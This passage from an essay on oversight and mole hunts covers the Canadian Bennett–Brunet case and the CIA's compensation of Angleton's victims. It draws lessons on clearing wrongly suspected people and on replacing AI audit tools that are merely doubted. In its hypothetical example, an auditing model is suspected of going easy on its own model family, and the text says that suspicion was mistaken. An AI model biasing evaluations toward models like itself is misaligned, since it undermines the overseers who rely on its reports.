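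A pattern that investigators find in files only after they have a suspect in mind deserves some distrust, since Golitsyn also found what he was looking for in files. But here the investigators could compare the pattern with operations in other parts of the country, which had succeeded in the same period. As head of Soviet counterintelligence, Bennett probably knew about many of those operations, so the comparison might have counted in his favour if anyone had made it in 1972.

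The investigators also had evidence from outside the files. Someone had found $960 in new $20 bills in Brunet's car in 1968, when he was short of money and earned less than $10,000 a year. A former hotel bar employee helped persuade them that Brunet had met his suspected KGB contact. They obtained his bank records and, in 1985 or early 1986, received further information that probably came from a Soviet defector. Brunet had died in April 1984, so he never answered the accusation and no court tested it. According to CSIS, investigators had tried as hard to prove his innocence as to identify the mole. In November 1987, CSIS told the government it was satisfied that he was the agent.

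Neither CSIS nor the RCMP told the public. Bennett had to ask a veterans' association for help in 1991, and the government cleared him in Parliament only in 1993, shortly after a television programme took up his case. He received $100,000 but no apology, and died in 2003. One retired colleague told McIntosh that the careers of six officers who stood by Bennett had also suffered.

By 1987 at the latest, the government could have cleared Bennett by announcing that the earlier suspicion was unfounded, without revealing how it had identified Brunet. The need to keep methods secret can justify withholding the reasons for a clearance, but it rarely justifies withholding the clearance itself.

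### What a cleared person is owed

The CIA compensated some of Angleton's victims, but not quickly. In 1980, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence explained that, under the government's chief auditor's reading of existing law, the agency's director had no power to pay employees for unjustified damage to their careers. That October, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1981* (1980) allowed the director to award money, reinstatement, promotion or other relief if he found, during that fiscal year, that allegations of disloyalty had unfairly harmed someone's career.

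Karlow waited much longer. He received nearly $500,000 and a secret medal in 1989, 26 years after Angleton forced him out, according to a Deseret News summary of the journalist David Wise's book *Molehunt*. By Wise's count, the mole hunt damaged or destroyed more than 120 careers. The newspaper says every officer who suffered received compensation, but only a few are publicly known to have been paid.

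Richard Kovich did not know the extent of the accusations against him until he requested his personnel files in the mid-1970s. According to The New York Sun's *Richard Kovich, 79, CIA Mole Suspect Who Cleared Name*, the agency had bugged his home and office and found nothing, yet Angleton had blocked his promotion. Kovich complained to George H. W. Bush, then the agency's director, who replied that Kovich's continued employment should be vindication enough. Kovich took his case to the Senate committee in 1978 and eventually won a six-figure settlement.

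When an oversight body clears someone, it should give them the result in writing and tell them what the accusation was, unless doing so would expose a confidential source. It should correct every file that mentions the suspicion, restore lost pay and seniority, and pay for legal or medical costs. If colleagues knew about the inquiry, a senior manager should tell them the outcome. If the public knew, the body should offer a public statement and an apology. Karlow's medal was secret, so it could do little for his reputation outside the agency.

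The body should secure the authority and the money to pay before it needs them. A non-profit evaluator can write these terms into its employment contracts and set aside a reserve or buy insurance. A government institute may need explicit legal authority. Without it, the director could find, as the CIA's did, that the law does not allow a payment everyone agrees is fair. Someone who did not take part in the inquiry should decide the amount.

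People who report a concern in good faith also need protection when it turns out to be wrong. The assessor who noticed the mild summaries was right about the summaries, even if the tool was not favouring its own model family. If people suffer for raising false alarms, the next person who sees something odd on a colleague's screen may keep quiet.

### Replacing a tool on mere doubt

A person is entitled to evidence, a chance to answer and a decision by a fixed date. A tool has no career or reputation to lose in the same way, so auditors may replace it because they are uneasy, a better one exists, or an inquiry would take longer than the switch. They need to consider only the cost and whether the replacement is good enough. In the example, a team with a tested spare from another vendor might reasonably change tools on the first day without ever learning why the summaries were mild.

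The team may replace a tool it still has doubts about, but it should record "replaced because of unresolved doubt", not "found to be biased", because other auditors may rely on the tool and its vendor may have a fair complaint. It should keep the old version, or at least its outputs, in case the question matters later. It also has to recheck past findings that depended on the tool, since replacing the tool does not correct reports the body has already published.

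An oversight body should not suspect people just because they chose or ran a tool it doubts. An assessor who used the lenient model for a year has probably made the same mistake as everyone else who trusted it. If the access records or the assessor's own work give other grounds for concern, the body can open a separate case, with its own explanations, tests and closing date.
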